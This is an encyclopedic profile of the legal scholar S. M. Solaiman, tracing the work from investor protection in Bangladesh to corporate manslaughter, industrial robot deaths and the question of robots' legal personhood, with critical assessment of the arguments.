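# S. M. Solaiman: the legal scholar's career and path from corporate liability to robots

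## Who is S. M. Solaiman, and what was the early research about?

S. M. Solaiman is a scholar of company law at the University of Wollongong in Australia. Solaiman's early publications concern investors in Bangladesh who bought shares based on false or incomplete information, and much of the later work concerns companies whose workers die on the job. Outside company law, Solaiman is known mostly for three articles, published in 2016 and 2017, on who should be held responsible when a robot causes harm. Their best-known conclusion is that robots do not qualify as legal persons.

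A legal person is an entity that the law treats as able to hold rights and owe duties, such as a human being or a company. Corporate criminal liability is the rule that a court can convict a company itself of a crime, and not only the people in it. The two ideas are hard to reconcile because a company can own a factory or sign a lease, but it has no mind and so cannot intend anything. Solaiman (2016), in *Corporate Manslaughter by Industrial Robots at Work*, illustrated this problem with *Continental Tyre and Rubber Co v Daimler*, an English case of 1915 about whether a company could have the character of an enemy. Lord Reading called the company "a living thing with a separate existence". Lord Justice Buckley, dissenting, held that a company has no mind except the minds of its members, and so can be neither loyal nor disloyal. Many countries still convict companies, but within limits. A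 company cannot commit perjury or bigamy, for instance, and Germany does not recognise corporate criminal liability, only regulatory fines.

### Degrees and posts

The fullest author note for Solaiman appears with *Corporate Manslaughter, Human Rights and Sustainable Development* in the Florida Journal of International Law. It lists four degrees: an LLB with Honours (a first degree in law), an LLM (a master's), a second LLM in Business Law, and a PhD in Corporate Law. Neither this note nor the 2016 one gives the universities or years.

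Solaiman very probably earned a doctorate at Wollongong. Two sentences in the abstract of a Wollongong doctoral thesis on share offers in Bangladesh also appear, almost word for word, in Solaiman's *Investor protection and civil liabilities for defective prospectuses* (2006), which the university's repository lists under the fuller name Sheikh Solaiman. This overlap is good evidence that Solaiman wrote the thesis, though weaker than a graduation record.

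Solaiman was already in Wollongong's Faculty of Law in October 2006, when *Investor protection and criminal liabilities for defective prospectuses* appeared. By 2016 Solaiman was a Senior Lecturer in the School of Law and an honorary consultant to Hoque & Associates, a law firm in Dhaka. The Florida article lists Solaiman as Associate Professor. The date of that promotion is unclear because the volume is dated 2023, but the journal produced the PDF in October 2025. One footnote cites a web page visited on 13 January 2023, so Solaiman was still working on the text then, but the journal could have updated the job title any time before printing.

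(A different S. M. Solaiman publishes in materials and biomedical science with Wollongong co-authors. A search by surname and university will mix the two up.)

### What Bangladesh changed in 1999

A company makes an initial public offering, or IPO, when it first sells shares to the public. It describes itself and its shares to investors in a prospectus. Under merit regulation, the regulator judges whether the offer is good enough for sale to the public. Under disclosure-based regulation, the company must publish the relevant facts and investors judge the offer for themselves. A weak company that a merit regulator could reject may therefore still sell shares under disclosure rules, provided it tells buyers how weak it is.

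In January 1999, Bangladesh replaced merit regulation of its securities market with disclosure-based regulation. Solaiman described the background in *Securities Market in Bangladesh* (2005). The market had opened in 1954 and had grown little in half a century, and a share scam in 1996 had destroyed what confidence investors had. The regulator hoped disclosure would bring them back. According to Solaiman, it imported the system from developed economies without any study of whether the Bangladeshi market could use it. It also left the old IPO law largely unchanged.

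Disclosure can protect investors when the company publishes the facts, investors understand them or pay an adviser who does, and someone holds the company liable if it lied. The Wollongong thesis found that Bangladesh was weak on all three. Prospectuses fell seriously short of full and fair disclosure. Small individual investors dominated the market, and investment advice was either unavailable or too expensive for those who needed it. Enforcement hardly functioned.

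Bangladesh had moved from merit regulation, which tries to stop bad offers before the sale, to disclosure, which relies more on remedies after the sale. Disclosure therefore depends heavily on the rules that make people liable for a false prospectus. The thesis found that these rules were unclear about who could be liable, allowed generous defences and imposed light penalties. Bangladeshi law had prohibited false statements in prospectuses for nearly fifty years, and companies had reportedly broken the prohibition many times, yet the thesis found no decided case on the subject.

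Solaiman was blunter in *Adoption of the Disclosure-Based Regulation for Investor Protection* (2005), asking in the subtitle whether the reform put the cart before the horse. The new rules and the government's succession of incentives for investors and companies were, Solaiman wrote, like "ointment on an infection which urgently needs antibiotic injections". The following year, Solaiman proposed keeping paternalistic merit regulation until the market had developed enough for disclosure to work.

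### A false prospectus, step by step

A hypothetical case shows where Bangladesh's Companies Act 1994 fails to protect investors. A textile company offers shares to the public, but its prospectus leaves out a large bank loan due in six months. A schoolteacher reads the prospectus, subscribes for 10,000 taka of shares, and loses all of it when the bank calls in the loan.

Before the sale, the company must deliver its prospectus to the Registrar of Joint Stock Companies. The Registrar must refuse to register it unless it is dated, covers the matters the Act lists, and comes with the written consent of the experts, auditors and bankers it names. These are checks on paperwork and do not require the Registrar to ask the bank about loans.

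The law appears to protect the teacher after the loss. An omission calculated to mislead counts as an untrue statement. *Legal recourse for a misstated prospectus*, a plain guide for investors in The Daily Star, describes two remedies. The teacher can cancel the share purchase or claim compensation from the directors, promoters and others behind the prospectus. The directors must then prove a defence. A director avoids liability by showing that, up to the allotment of the shares, they had reasonable grounds to believe the statement was true. If the statement came from an expert, the director need only have reproduced it fairly and had good reason to think the expert was competent and willing to be quoted.

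So if the loan is missing from the audited accounts, the directors point to the auditor. The Act makes the auditor liable too, as an expert who consented to the statement, but the auditor can plead competence and an honest, reasonable belief in the figures. (Who has to answer, out of a company and the several people inside and around it, is a question that Solaiman would later ask about deaths at work.)

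Even if the teacher could beat all of these defences, the protection would still fail because the teacher would have to sue alone. Solaiman (2009), in *Investor protection by securities regulators in the primary share markets*, pointed out that shareholders in Bangladesh had no class action, meaning a single suit on behalf of everyone with the same complaint, and that the regulator had no authority to sue for compensation on their behalf. A suit against a board of directors over 10,000 taka may well cost more than it recovers, and the same goes for the other small subscribers, so their losses could add up to millions without any one of them having a claim worth bringing.

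Under the Companies Act, people who authorised the untrue prospectus face up to two years in prison, a fine of up to 5,000 taka, or both. For knowingly or recklessly inducing someone to invest by a false statement, the maximum rises to five years and 15,000 taka. If the textile company raised 100 million taka, the smaller fine is 0.005% of the proceeds and half of what the teacher alone lost. Prison is a serious threat, but only if somebody prosecutes. Securities law adds further rules. The Daily Star says defrauded investors will get legal recourse, and advises readers to study a prospectus carefully before they buy. That advice looks more useful than the promise of recourse, given the missing case law.

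### What the comparisons with other countries added

From 2005 to 2009 Solaiman studied each part of Bangladesh's enforcement system and compared it with its foreign equivalents. Three articles used India and Malaysia, which are closer to Bangladesh in region and legal inheritance than the United States is. One covers civil liability, one covers criminal liability, and *Investor Protection through Administrative Enforcement of Disclosure Requirements in Prospectuses* (2005) covers enforcement by the authorities themselves. Bangladesh divided that job between the Registrar, who worked under company law, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, which worked under securities law. Solaiman found that investors had a weak ability to seek a remedy and that the commission was inefficient in dispensing justice. Solaiman argued that the commission needed freedom from government interference and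 that, until enforcement improved, Bangladesh should put prevention first by educating investors and having officials verify each prospectus before its issue.

Verification is more limited than merit regulation. An official verifying a prospectus checks whether the loan exists, but does not have to decide whether the shares are a good buy. Verification would have helped the schoolteacher, and it is compatible with a disclosure system.

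In a 2009 comparison with Australia, Solaiman turned to the regulators. Solaiman found that, besides lacking the power to sue, they had too few experienced and well-trained staff and no authority over the auditors and lawyers who help prepare defective prospectuses. Solaiman argued that even good regulators would not be enough, and that investors had to learn to protect themselves from the greed of companies selling shares.

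These comparisons rest on a qualitative reading of laws and archival records. That is the right way to establish that Australia gives its regulator a power that Bangladesh withholds, but it cannot show how much less Bangladeshi investors would lose if their regulator had the same power. Solaiman's own complaint about 1999 also raises a problem for the method. If it was a mistake to import disclosure rules from rich countries without checking local conditions, then Australian enforcement powers need the same check before anyone imports them.

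The case for going back to merit regulation has a similar problem. Officials have more to do under merit regulation than under disclosure, because they have to judge a business as well as its documents, and Solaiman found that these officials lacked training and were exposed to political interference. Merit regulation was also still in force in 1996 and did not prevent the scam. That is weaker evidence against it than it seems, because a check on new share offers may not affect later trading. Still, the record gives more support to the claim that disclosure came too early than to the proposal to return to merit regulation.

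### Doubts about disclosure in rich countries

In the 2005 and 2006 articles, Solaiman treated disclosure as effective in developed markets, but by 2013 no longer took that for granted. *Revisiting securities regulation in the aftermath of the global financial crisis* (2013) examines the United States, which adopted disclosure-based regulation in 1933. The reform was supposed to replace *caveat emptor* ("let the buyer beware") with *caveat venditor* ("let the seller beware"). Solaiman argued that the causes of the financial crisis showed that this had happened only in theory. Sellers still benefited from the old rule in practice, helped by complex derivatives (contracts whose value depends on another asset) that hid the risks they carried. Solaiman wanted merit regulation for public offers of such products and disclosure for everything else.

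The remedy is similar to the one proposed for Bangladesh, but the reason is different. Bangladesh's problem was the weakness of its investors and the institutions around them, which development would eventually correct. Complex derivatives are flawed as products, so the problem remains even in a developed market. The earlier plan to use merit regulation until the market matured, then switch to disclosure, was therefore too simple for at least some of the products sold in mature markets.

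Solaiman has since returned to the subject of Bangladesh in *Depletion in Investor Confidence Entails Reflection of Regulators* (2024), published in the Ohio Northern University International Law Journal. The paper views the country's disclosure regime in light of Australia's design and distribution obligations, which make firms responsible for whether a financial product suits the ordinary investors who buy it. In January 2026 Regulation Asia reported that Australia's Federal Court had fined an Australian Unity fund A$7.1 million for failing to ensure that a product was suitable for retail investors. Such a duty falls somewhere between the two systems that Bangladesh has tried. No official has to approve the product, but the seller must do more than publish facts and leave the buyer to make sense of them. The duty has obvious appeal for a market full of small investors without advisers,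 but it needs a regulator able to enforce it, and enforcement was where Bangladesh was weakest.

Bangladesh has rewritten its rules on share offers. The Financial Express' *Future profitability to drive IPO share pricing under 2025 rules* describes a shift from the 2015 rules towards valuation by several methods and a larger role for institutions in setting the price. Under the new rules, BSEC (2025), the country's securities commission, limits bids to within 25% of an indicative price. These changes partly address one of Solaiman's oldest concerns, that small investors had to judge share offers without expert help, but a fairer price does not by itself enable investors to recover money lost to a false prospectus.

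## How did work on companies that kill lead to robots?

On 24 November 2012 a fire at Tazreen Fashions, a nine-storey garment factory near Dhaka, killed more than a hundred workers. (Solaiman's articles give the toll as both 112 and about 130.) Solaiman had spent years studying who should be held responsible when a Bangladeshi company misleads its investors, and the fire raised the same question about companies whose workers die. The law was enforced no better in these cases. Solaiman and Begum (2014), in *Impunity of frequent corporate homicides by recurrent fires at garment factories*, cited a count by the International Labour Rights Forum, a Washington group, of at least 1,000 deaths in Bangladeshi garment factories between 1990 and 2012, for which the courts had punished nobody.

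The Tazreen building had no emergency exits. All three staircases ended inside the ground floor, where the company stored cotton without permission and where the fire started. Two mid-level managers blocked the way to the stairs and told frightened workers to keep working. The exit gates were locked. Bangladesh's Labour Act requires an alternative exit, doors that open from inside during working hours and, in factories with more than fifty workers, an annual fire drill. The fire service had warned the managing director several times.

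Solaiman's *Unprecedented factory fire of Tazreen Fashions in Bangladesh* reviewed the country's safety legislation and concluded that the company and its executives could all be liable under it, but that the duties needed to be clearer and the penalties higher. His article with Afroza Begum, a research fellow at Wollongong, addressed the more serious charge of homicide. A magistrate had accepted charges of culpable homicide against 13 people, including the managing director, who owned the factory, but not against the company itself. Solaiman and Begum found it unclear how the homicide provisions of the Penal Code of 1860 applied to companies at all. They compared the code with corporate killing statutes in the United Kingdom and the Australian Capital Territory, and with case law from New South Wales, and recommended a separate statute for Bangladesh. In October 2025, workplace deaths in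 the country were still going without justice, according to The Daily Star's *Workplace deaths recurring for culture of impunity*.

### The shop manager and the company's mind

A company can commit manslaughter at common law, but under the identification doctrine it has a guilty mind only if a senior person who counts as its "directing mind" has one.

In the leading case, *Tesco Supermarkets v Nattrass*, a Tesco shop advertised washing powder at a reduced price, ran out of the marked-down packets and charged a customer the full price. The shop's manager should have checked the shelves. Tesco argued that the fault lay with the manager, as a person separate from the company, and the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, agreed. Lord Reid said that a directing mind acts "as the company", while everybody else acts for it. Lord Denning had earlier compared a company's directors to its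 brain and its ordinary staff to its hands, and on this view the shop manager was one of the hands.

Solaiman reads *Tesco* as indicating that only a member of the board can be a directing mind. Lord Reid's list was slightly wider, including the managing director and perhaps other superior officers, but neither version covers a plant manager or a foreman. In 1995 the Supreme Court of Victoria acquitted AC Hatrick Chemicals of manslaughter partly because the two employees at fault, a plant engineer and a plant manager, did not embody the company's guiding mind.

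Other branches of law avoid this problem through vicarious liability, which makes an employer liable for what staff do in the course of their work. The common law does not allow it for manslaughter, and the courts also refuse to add together the small faults of several employees into one large fault of the company. The doctrine therefore works tolerably well against a workshop whose owner buys the machines and stands on the factory floor, but badly against a company with 10,000 staff, whose directors may never have seen the machine that killed someone. It perversely protects such a company for delegating safety.

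Tazreen would have been a fairly easy case under the doctrine, because one man owned and ran the factory. Solaiman and Begum thought a court could attribute the managing director's conduct to the company without difficulty. The doctrine becomes a serious obstacle only when the company is bigger or the fault lies with more junior staff.

Britain moved away from the doctrine in its Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007, which bases liability on serious failures of management. Solaiman counts 23 companies that British courts convicted of corporate manslaughter between February 2011 and November 2015, and treats this as evidence that the reform worked. The reform probably did help, but the count does not show how many of the companies were large.

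### A death at Volkswagen

On 29 June 2015 a stationary robot at a Volkswagen factory in Germany killed a 22-year-old worker who was trying to set it up. Solaiman opens *Corporate Manslaughter by Industrial Robots at Work* with this death and a few accident statistics. The article's subtitle asks who should go on trial. Solaiman probably took that question from the headline of a Washington Post report on the death, which the article cites.

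Solaiman's route from garment fires to robots is less certain. Solaiman does not explain it in the robot article or cite the garment article there, so the link is an inference from dates and shared material, though a fairly safe one. In both articles, Solaiman uses the same four-part test for manslaughter, taken from the same New South Wales case, and supports it with many of the same precedents. Solaiman seems to have had an analysis ready and applied it to a new kind of death. The robot article belongs to a 2016 volume but appeared on the journal's website only on 29 March 2017, so all the robot work came out within a short period.

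Solaiman first wrote that the Volkswagen death happened at a factory in Frankfurt. A companion article, *Liability for industrial manslaughter caused by robots under statutory laws in Australia* (Solaiman, 2017), correctly gives the location as Kassel. The plant is at Baunatal, just outside that city. Solaiman added that German prosecutors had still not decided whom to charge.

The 2016 article reports that robots killed at least 26 people at work in the United States over 30 years. The companion article gives a compatible figure of at least 33 deaths and injuries combined. Both articles report 77 robot accidents in Britain in 2005, in which robots crushed people, hit them on the head or poured molten aluminium over them. Solaiman does not call these accidents fatal in either article, but he describes all 77 as fatal in his third robot article, on legal personality. This is almost certainly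 a mistake, because Britain had a little over 200 deaths at work from all causes in a year at that time, and robots can hardly have caused a third of them.

There is no figure for deaths caused by robots in Australia, the country whose law Solaiman was analysing. Solaiman asked the state and federal authorities for one, and none could provide it. The 639 Australian deaths that Solaiman cites for 2006 to 2011 come from a study of machinery, plant and power tools in general. The case for reform therefore rests much more on how the law would treat a robot death than on how many there have been.

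### Four elements and one death

Manslaughter by criminal negligence means causing a death without intending it, by falling so far below reasonable care that the conduct deserves criminal punishment. Solaiman takes its elements from *Cittadini v R*, a 2009 decision of the New South Wales Court of Criminal Appeal. The prosecution must prove all four beyond reasonable doubt:

1. The accused owed the dead person a duty of care.
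2. The accused breached it, by doing something a reasonable person in that position would not have done, or by failing to do something a reasonable person would have done.
3. The breach was gross. It fell far short of reasonable care and carried such a risk of death or serious bodily harm that it deserves to count as a crime.
4. The act or omission caused the death.

Suppose a factory in New South Wales keeps a welding robot in a fenced cell. The manufacturer instructs users to cut the power before anyone goes in. A part jams near the end of a shift, and the supervisor, who knows the instructions, sends a worker in with the power on because a restart takes twenty minutes. The robot resumes its cycle and crushes the worker.

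The supervisor faces a serious risk of conviction. Solaiman argues that everyone involved in operating an industrial robot owes a duty to the people it could foreseeably hurt, and the supervisor clearly breached that duty. To decide whether the breach was gross, the jury must ask whether a reasonable person with the supervisor's experience and knowledge would have seen a high risk of death or serious injury. It does not matter whether the supervisor actually thought about the risk. A jury could easily decide that saving twenty minutes was no excuse. The supervisor's conduct must also be a substantial and operating cause of the death, though not necessarily the only one. Blaming the robot does not help, because the law treats it as a thing and its movement does not break the chain of causation.

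The managing director was across town at the time. The director still owes a duty, because the law counts a managing director as an employer alongside the company, and liability depends on what the director did beforehand. If the manufacturer had warned that operators needed training and the director refused to arrange it, a prosecutor might prove gross negligence. Solaiman gives almost the same example. The director might then blame the supervisor for the death, but that defence has limits. In *R v DPP, ex parte Jones*, an English case that Solaiman discusses in the later Florida article, the court held that a crane operator's inadvertent mistake did not break the chain of causation from the employer's failure to set up a safe system of work. The court added that an employee's independent act of gross negligence perhaps would have broken it, and the supervisor's decision might qualify.

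If the director instead paid for the training, told supervisors never to skip the power switch and checked that they obeyed, there is no breach and so no crime.

The company is guilty of manslaughter if the director is, but not if only the supervisor is, because the supervisor works for the company but does not control it.

The outcome is stranger when several people share the fault. Suppose a maintenance manager left a broken gate sensor unrepaired for a month, a training officer never passed on the manual, and the supervisor wrongly believed the sensor would stop the robot. Each was careless, but perhaps none was careless enough to be convicted of manslaughter. Courts applying the common law do not add their carelessness together, so nobody is guilty of manslaughter, even though the factory as a whole was plainly dangerous.

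### Whom Solaiman would put on trial

Solaiman argues that the employing company, its senior executives, its supervisors and anyone else connected with operating the robot may all face trial. The authorities should begin with the employer, who has the main responsibility for keeping workers safe. Negligence that is not gross belongs under safety legislation and civil law. If the machine was defective, the employer should sue the manufacturer and recover compensation for the family. If nobody was at fault, the death is an accident and a matter for insurance. Solaiman does not address the criminal liability of designers and manufacturers, although readers would expect an article about killer robots to cover it.

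The argument depends less on robots than the title suggests. Every step of the worked case would come out the same with a hydraulic press. Solaiman does add that robots are complex. Many people design and program them, and their possible defects oblige an employer to warn, train, maintain and supervise. Companies mostly give those jobs to people well below the board, so more robots mean more places where someone junior can be at fault and the identification doctrine protects the company. That seems right, but it makes robots a harder example of an old problem, and Solaiman's proposed remedy isn't specific to them.

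Solaiman's argument also has a gap, because it does not explain why prosecutors could not rely on a company's failure to act. Both the garment article and the robot article describe courts in England and New Zealand treating such a failure as the company's own, with no need to find a guilty executive. Not repairing a sensor and not providing training are both failures to act, so if this route were open for manslaughter, the doctrine would hardly matter in most robot cases. The route may well be closed, since the English case, *R v Gateway Foodmarkets*, was a prosecution under safety legislation, and Solaiman also cites authority that a company cannot be guilty of manslaughter unless an individual is.

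Robotics Law Journal (2016) took a more relaxed view, arguing that British workplace equipment rules already made it very difficult for a company to hide behind a robot's "decision". Solaiman would accept that safety offences are available, but objects that they carry less moral condemnation than manslaughter and that companies treat fines as a cost of doing business. Solaiman also cites British research from the 1990s that examined 739 workplace deaths and found that management could have prevented 70% of them by taking precautions. If so, there is a good reason to charge management with manslaughter.

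The article ends with a call for a corporate manslaughter statute in New South Wales but does not include a draft. An earlier bill there, from 2005, would have allowed fines of A$5 million for companies and five years in prison for individuals, but parliament did not pass it.

### What the new offences changed

Industrial manslaughter is a statutory offence in Australian jurisdictions that covers causing a death at work through negligence or recklessness. The ACT passed the first such law in 2003. Solaiman's companion article, published in The Company Lawyer in 2017, moves from the common law to these statutory offences. Solaiman later cited it to support the point that the ACT passed its law because the existing law had proved ineffective for convicting businesses.

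The ACT law changes the result of the hypothetical case. Under the territory's Criminal Code, a court may judge a company's conduct "as a whole" by combining what several employees, agents or officers did. The unrepaired sensor, the missing manual and the supervisor's mistake can together make the company negligent, even if no single person was negligent enough to convict. To prove recklessness, which means knowingly taking an unjustified risk, a prosecutor can rely on corporate culture, such as a factory's routine tolerance of people entering the cell with the power on.

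In the Florida article, Solaiman compares the first three Australian jurisdictions to legislate. The main differences are these:

| | ACT | Queensland | Northern Territory |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 2004, rewritten 2021 | 2017 | February 2020 |
| Whose death counts | Workers and other people | Workers at the workplace | Anyone owed a safety duty |
| Required fault | Recklessness or negligence | Negligence | Intentional conduct, plus recklessness or negligence |
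| Can a court combine employees' faults? | Yes | No express rule | Yes |

Among other changes, Solaiman recommends that the Northern Territory drop the word "intentionally", which gives defendants an extra argument in a case about carelessness. Solaiman also wants the Territory to make clear that a defendant's conduct need only be a substantial cause of death, since a defence lawyer could otherwise point to the victim's poor health. Queensland, in Solaiman's view, should protect people who work away from the main site and state that the accused must have breached a safety duty. The dictionary in Queensland's statute refers readers to section 30 for the meaning of that duty, and section 30 refers them to three sections that do not define it. Solaiman also wants all three jurisdictions to adopt the common law's account of gross negligence, which refers to a high risk of death or serious harm,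 because the criminal codes of the ACT and the Northern Territory are vague about what harm the risk must involve.

Another proposal is that Queensland add recklessness. This would do less to secure convictions, because negligence is already enough to convict there and is easier to prove. It would mainly help justify a heavier sentence.

The article is inconsistent about how to prove a company's negligence, the question that matters most for large companies. In the main analysis, Solaiman finds that Queensland has no rule on this and should copy one from the other two jurisdictions, since the identification doctrine could otherwise return. In the conclusions, he writes that all three already allow faults to be combined. The main analysis is more convincing because Solaiman goes through the provisions there and finds none for Queensland.

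New South Wales eventually got its statute. HFW's *Understanding Industrial Manslaughter Offences* (2024) lists the offence in section 34C of the state's Work Health and Safety Act, along with offences in six other states and territories and at the federal level. Tasmania was then the only state or territory without one, according to HR Legal (2024). These reforms had little to do with robots. In *The problems with Australia's industrial manslaughter laws*, Neilson (2026) traces them to two incidents in Queensland in October 2016, when a concrete wall crushed two construction workers and a ride at the Dreamworld theme park killed four people. She gives fault elements for every state and territory, including Tasmania, and they still differ. For example, New South Wales requires gross negligence, while Victoria requires negligence.

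### Have the laws reduced deaths?

Solaiman writes that Australia's industrial manslaughter laws have started to reduce deaths, citing only a December 2021 newsletter in which Queensland's safety regulator reported a continued fall in workplace deaths. This is weak evidence that the laws reduced deaths nationally, because it comes from one state and deaths can fall for many other reasons, such as workers moving out of dangerous industries. L&E Global (2024), an alliance of employment law firms, later reported that 200 workers were killed in the latest year, above the five-year average of 180. One bad year does not prove that the laws failed, but it leaves Solaiman's claim with little support.

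There have also been few convictions, according to research by Trajce Cvetkovski, of the Australian Catholic University, and the barrister Neville Weston, which Neilson reports. Prosecutors in Queensland seldom charge industrial manslaughter and often charge the lesser offence of exposing someone to a risk of death or serious injury. This finding counts against the hope that easier rules of proof would lead to regular convictions. It does not refute Solaiman's claim about deaths, because a law can deter people without many prosecutions.

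The convictions tended to involve companies with few people at the top. HFW describes a Queensland case in which a court fined the company A$3 million and gave its two directors suspended prison sentences. HR Legal reports a Victorian case in which the court convicted a company and its sole director, who received 200 hours of unpaid community work. An appeal court later raised the company's fine to A$3 million. Jeffrey Owen, of Owen's Electric Motor Rewinds, received five years in prison, suspended after 18 months, for a death under a generator. In companies like these, the person in charge is easy to identify, so the old doctrine might have been enough.

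The Mastermyne case is a better test of the reform. A court fined the company A$7 million for industrial manslaughter after an underground roof collapse killed a miner, and prosecutors charged no individual officer with that offence. Under the common law as Solaiman describes it, they would also have had to prove a directing mind guilty. But the penalty was a fine, and Solaiman had said that companies treat fines as a business expense.

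## Why does Solaiman deny that robots are legal persons, and does the argument hold?

In the manslaughter articles, Solaiman treats a robot as a thing, so the blame for a death always falls on a company or a human being. In the third robot article, *Legal personality of robots, corporations, idols and chimpanzees*, Solaiman (2017) defends that starting point by arguing that robots are ineligible to be legal persons. It appeared online in November 2016 and in the journal *Artificial Intelligence and Law* the following year.

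Solaiman was answering writers who wanted the law to recognise robots as persons. In Solaiman's view, their main aim was to free the makers and users of robots from liability. They usually compared robots with companies, and sometimes with animals or religious idols. Solaiman therefore asks why the law accepts companies and some idols as persons but not chimpanzees, and which of these a robot resembles.

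### The three requirements

Solaiman draws the requirements from dictionaries, judgments and legal theorists, many of them writing in the early twentieth century. A legal person must:

1. be capable of being a subject of law, and not merely an object that others own;
2. be able to exercise rights and perform duties;
3. have awareness and choice in enjoying its rights.

The American jurist Arthur Corbin offered a simple test for awareness. Someone with a right should be able to answer "What must another do for me?", and someone with a duty should be able to answer "What must I do for another?" If a neighbour owes you $100, you, unlike a car, know that you can demand the money and can choose to forget the debt.

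Solaiman's argument depends mostly on the ability to have rights and duties. Solaiman concludes that courts consider only this ability when no statute defines who is a person.

### Companies, idols and chimpanzees

A company would fail this test on its own, since it cannot understand a command or do anything without people. Solaiman says it passes because the law credits it with the attributes of the people behind it. If a court orders a company to clean up a river, its managers have to organise the work. If the court fines the company, its shareholders lose money.

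Hindu idols pass in the same way. In *Mullick v Mullick* (1925), the Privy Council, which heard final appeals from British India, dealt with a family's dispute over control and worship of its idol. Lord Shaw called the idol a "juristic entity" that could sue and be sued. The person in charge of the idol expresses its will and looks after its interests, with powers like those of someone managing an infant heir's estate.

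The Nonhuman Rights Project, an American campaign group, tried to have chimpanzees recognised as legal persons by asking New York courts for habeas corpus, an order that makes a captor justify holding a prisoner. In *Lavery* (2014), an intermediate appeal court refused the order for a chimpanzee called Tommy because chimpanzees cannot bear legal duties or answer for what they do. In *Stanley* (2015), Justice Barbara Jaffe refused it for two chimpanzees that Stony Brook University was using in biomedical research. She had evidence that chimpanzees recognise themselves in mirrors, learn sign language and share almost 99% of their DNA with humans, but the legal test was whether they could bear duties, not whether they were intelligent or autonomous.

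Solaiman argues that robots, like chimpanzees, are not legal persons. Robots may communicate, know something about themselves and the world, and show some intentionality and creativity, but chimpanzees were denied legal personhood despite having similar abilities. Robots also differ from companies, because a company is made up of people and a robot is only built by them.

The two chimpanzee rulings support this argument less than they seem to. Solaiman acknowledges that Jaffe followed *Lavery* because she considered it binding, and the Nonhuman Rights Project says that was her only reason. The rulings therefore amount to one decision on the point, and the second came from a trial court (New York calls its main trial court the Supreme Court). In *A New York Appellate Court Takes a First Swing at Chimpanzee Personhood*, Steven Wise, the chimpanzees' lawyer, called the duties requirement unprecedented.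 He was not neutral, but later judges also had doubts about it.

### Should courts punish robots?

Gabriel Hallevy, a criminal law scholar, made the boldest case for treating robots like companies in two articles in 2010 and a 2013 book, *When Robots Kill*. Hallevy argued that courts convict companies even though companies have no soul. AI systems are taking over more and more human activities, as companies did, and some have already been involved in offences. Hallevy thought that robots could commit the physical act of a crime and have the state of mind it requires, and that punishing them could serve the usual aims of punishment.

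Solaiman replies that a company's punishment falls on the people who own or manage it, but that nobody bears a robot's punishment in this way. This is only partly right, because if a court ordered the destruction of a $200,000 robot, its owner would lose $200,000, much as shareholders lose money when a court fines their company. A better reply is that the court could fine the owner if the owner was at fault, and that convicting the robot as well would add little.

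Solaiman also objects that Hallevy goes straight to criminal liability without first showing that robots are legal persons. A criminal act also requires a willed movement, and Solaiman says robots have no intentions or desires. This is in tension with Solaiman's own list of robot abilities, which includes "some degree of intentionality", though according to a footnote, computer scientists use such words in a technical sense.

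Visa Kurki, a legal philosopher at the University of Helsinki, is more sympathetic to punishment in *Legal Personhood* (2023). Kurki accepts that AI may not deserve punishment in the way people do, but thinks deterrence might still work on it. A court could fine an AI system that owned property, or order it reprogrammed or destroyed. However, a fine would deter only a system designed to avoid losing money, and its designer could usually have made it follow the legal rule instead.

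Solaiman promised a separate critique of Hallevy's claims about what robots can do and whether human punishments suit them. Solaiman does not appear to have published it, or any other work on AI after the three robot articles.

### The proposed remedy

Solaiman would make the people and companies involved with a robot pay for the harm it causes, as with deaths at work. If a hospital's delivery robot knocks down a visitor because of a faulty sensor, the manufacturer, the hospital or both may be liable, depending on who was at fault. If investigators find neither fault nor a scientific explanation for an accident, the victim would claim from an insurance scheme, which Solaiman wants to be mandatory.

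David Vladeck, an American law professor, had suggested treating a fully autonomous machine as a person for civil claims and having it carry its own insurance, which its owner and others would help pay for. Solaiman asks why other people should pay the premiums if the robot is a separate person. But they would have to pay under Solaiman's scheme too, since robots have no money. The schemes differ instead in whether the visitor's claim is against the robot. Solaiman does not say who must buy the insurance or how much it should cover.

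The best argument for the remedy is that people take more care when they may have to pay for the harm they cause, and shifting liability to a robot would weaken that incentive. This argument would apply even if robots met all three requirements.

### Infants and robot managers

A newborn baby is a legal person, although she cannot perform duties, choose how to use her rights or answer either of Corbin's questions. Solaiman does not apply the test to newborns because the article leaves human beings out of the comparison. The omission is strange, since the passage from *Mullick* that Solaiman quotes compares the idol to an infant.

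If a legal person must have both rights and duties, infants are not persons, a result Kurki calls "unpalatable". Kurki also reports a complaint by the Nonhuman Rights Project that many of the scholars cited in *Lavery* thought either one was enough. Bryant Smith, one of Solaiman's own sources, is ambiguous on this. He wrote in 1928 that a legal person is the subject of rights and duties, but in the next sentence that conferring rights *or* imposing duties confers personality.

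Solaiman could answer that a guardian supplies whatever the baby lacks, as managers do for companies and idols. But then a robot could have a guardian too. A legislature could require every delivery robot to have a registered manager, who keeps a compensation fund in the robot's name and represents it in court. The robot would then have property, somebody to speak for it and somebody to obey a judge's orders, so it would be at least as well equipped as the idol.

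Solaiman answers that companies and idols are composed of human beings. That is a fair description of a company, but an idol is a statue. Solaiman concedes that idols and robots are both artefacts that people can destroy, but says the idol differs "because of its being a juristic person". This is circular, because the question was why the law should make the idol a juristic person and not the robot.

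A better way to distinguish idols from robots is by the purpose of their legal personality. An idol's personality gives property dedicated to worship an owner that outlasts any particular manager. A robot's personality would need a comparable purpose, and if its only purpose were to pay victims, insurance could probably do that instead. This is a good reason not to make robots legal persons, but it does not make them ineligible.

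### What New York's highest court did with the duties argument

The duties argument came before the New York Court of Appeals in 2018, when the court declined to hear an appeal about Tommy and another chimpanzee, Kiko. Judge Fahey (2018), in *Matter of Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v. Lavery*, agreed with that outcome but stressed that it was not a ruling on the merits. Infants and comatose adults cannot bear duties either, Fahey wrote, and nobody thinks it improper to seek habeas corpus for them. A lower court had answered that infants and comatose people are still human, but Fahey replied that this made the decision depend on species alone.

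The court did rule on the merits in 2022, in a case about Happy, an elephant who had lived at the Bronx Zoo for 45 years. Happy lost 5–2, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Bronx Zoo elephant named Happy isn’t a person, court rules* (2022). In *Matter of Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v Breheny*, Chief Judge DiFiore (2022) wrote for the majority that habeas corpus protects the liberty of human beings because they are human. She also feared a flood of claims that would disrupt farming, medical research and pet ownership.

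DiFiore treated duties as a supporting point. The 2014 court had said that the law "consistently" defined personhood by both rights and duties, but she said only that personhood was "often connected" with the capacity for duties. To account for infants, who cannot take on duties, she argued that human beings as a species can, while animals cannot, "neither individually nor collectively". Judge Wilson, dissenting, thought that the duties argument confused the ability to confer rights with the ability to hold them, since people give rights to animals all the time even though elephants cannot give rights to people.

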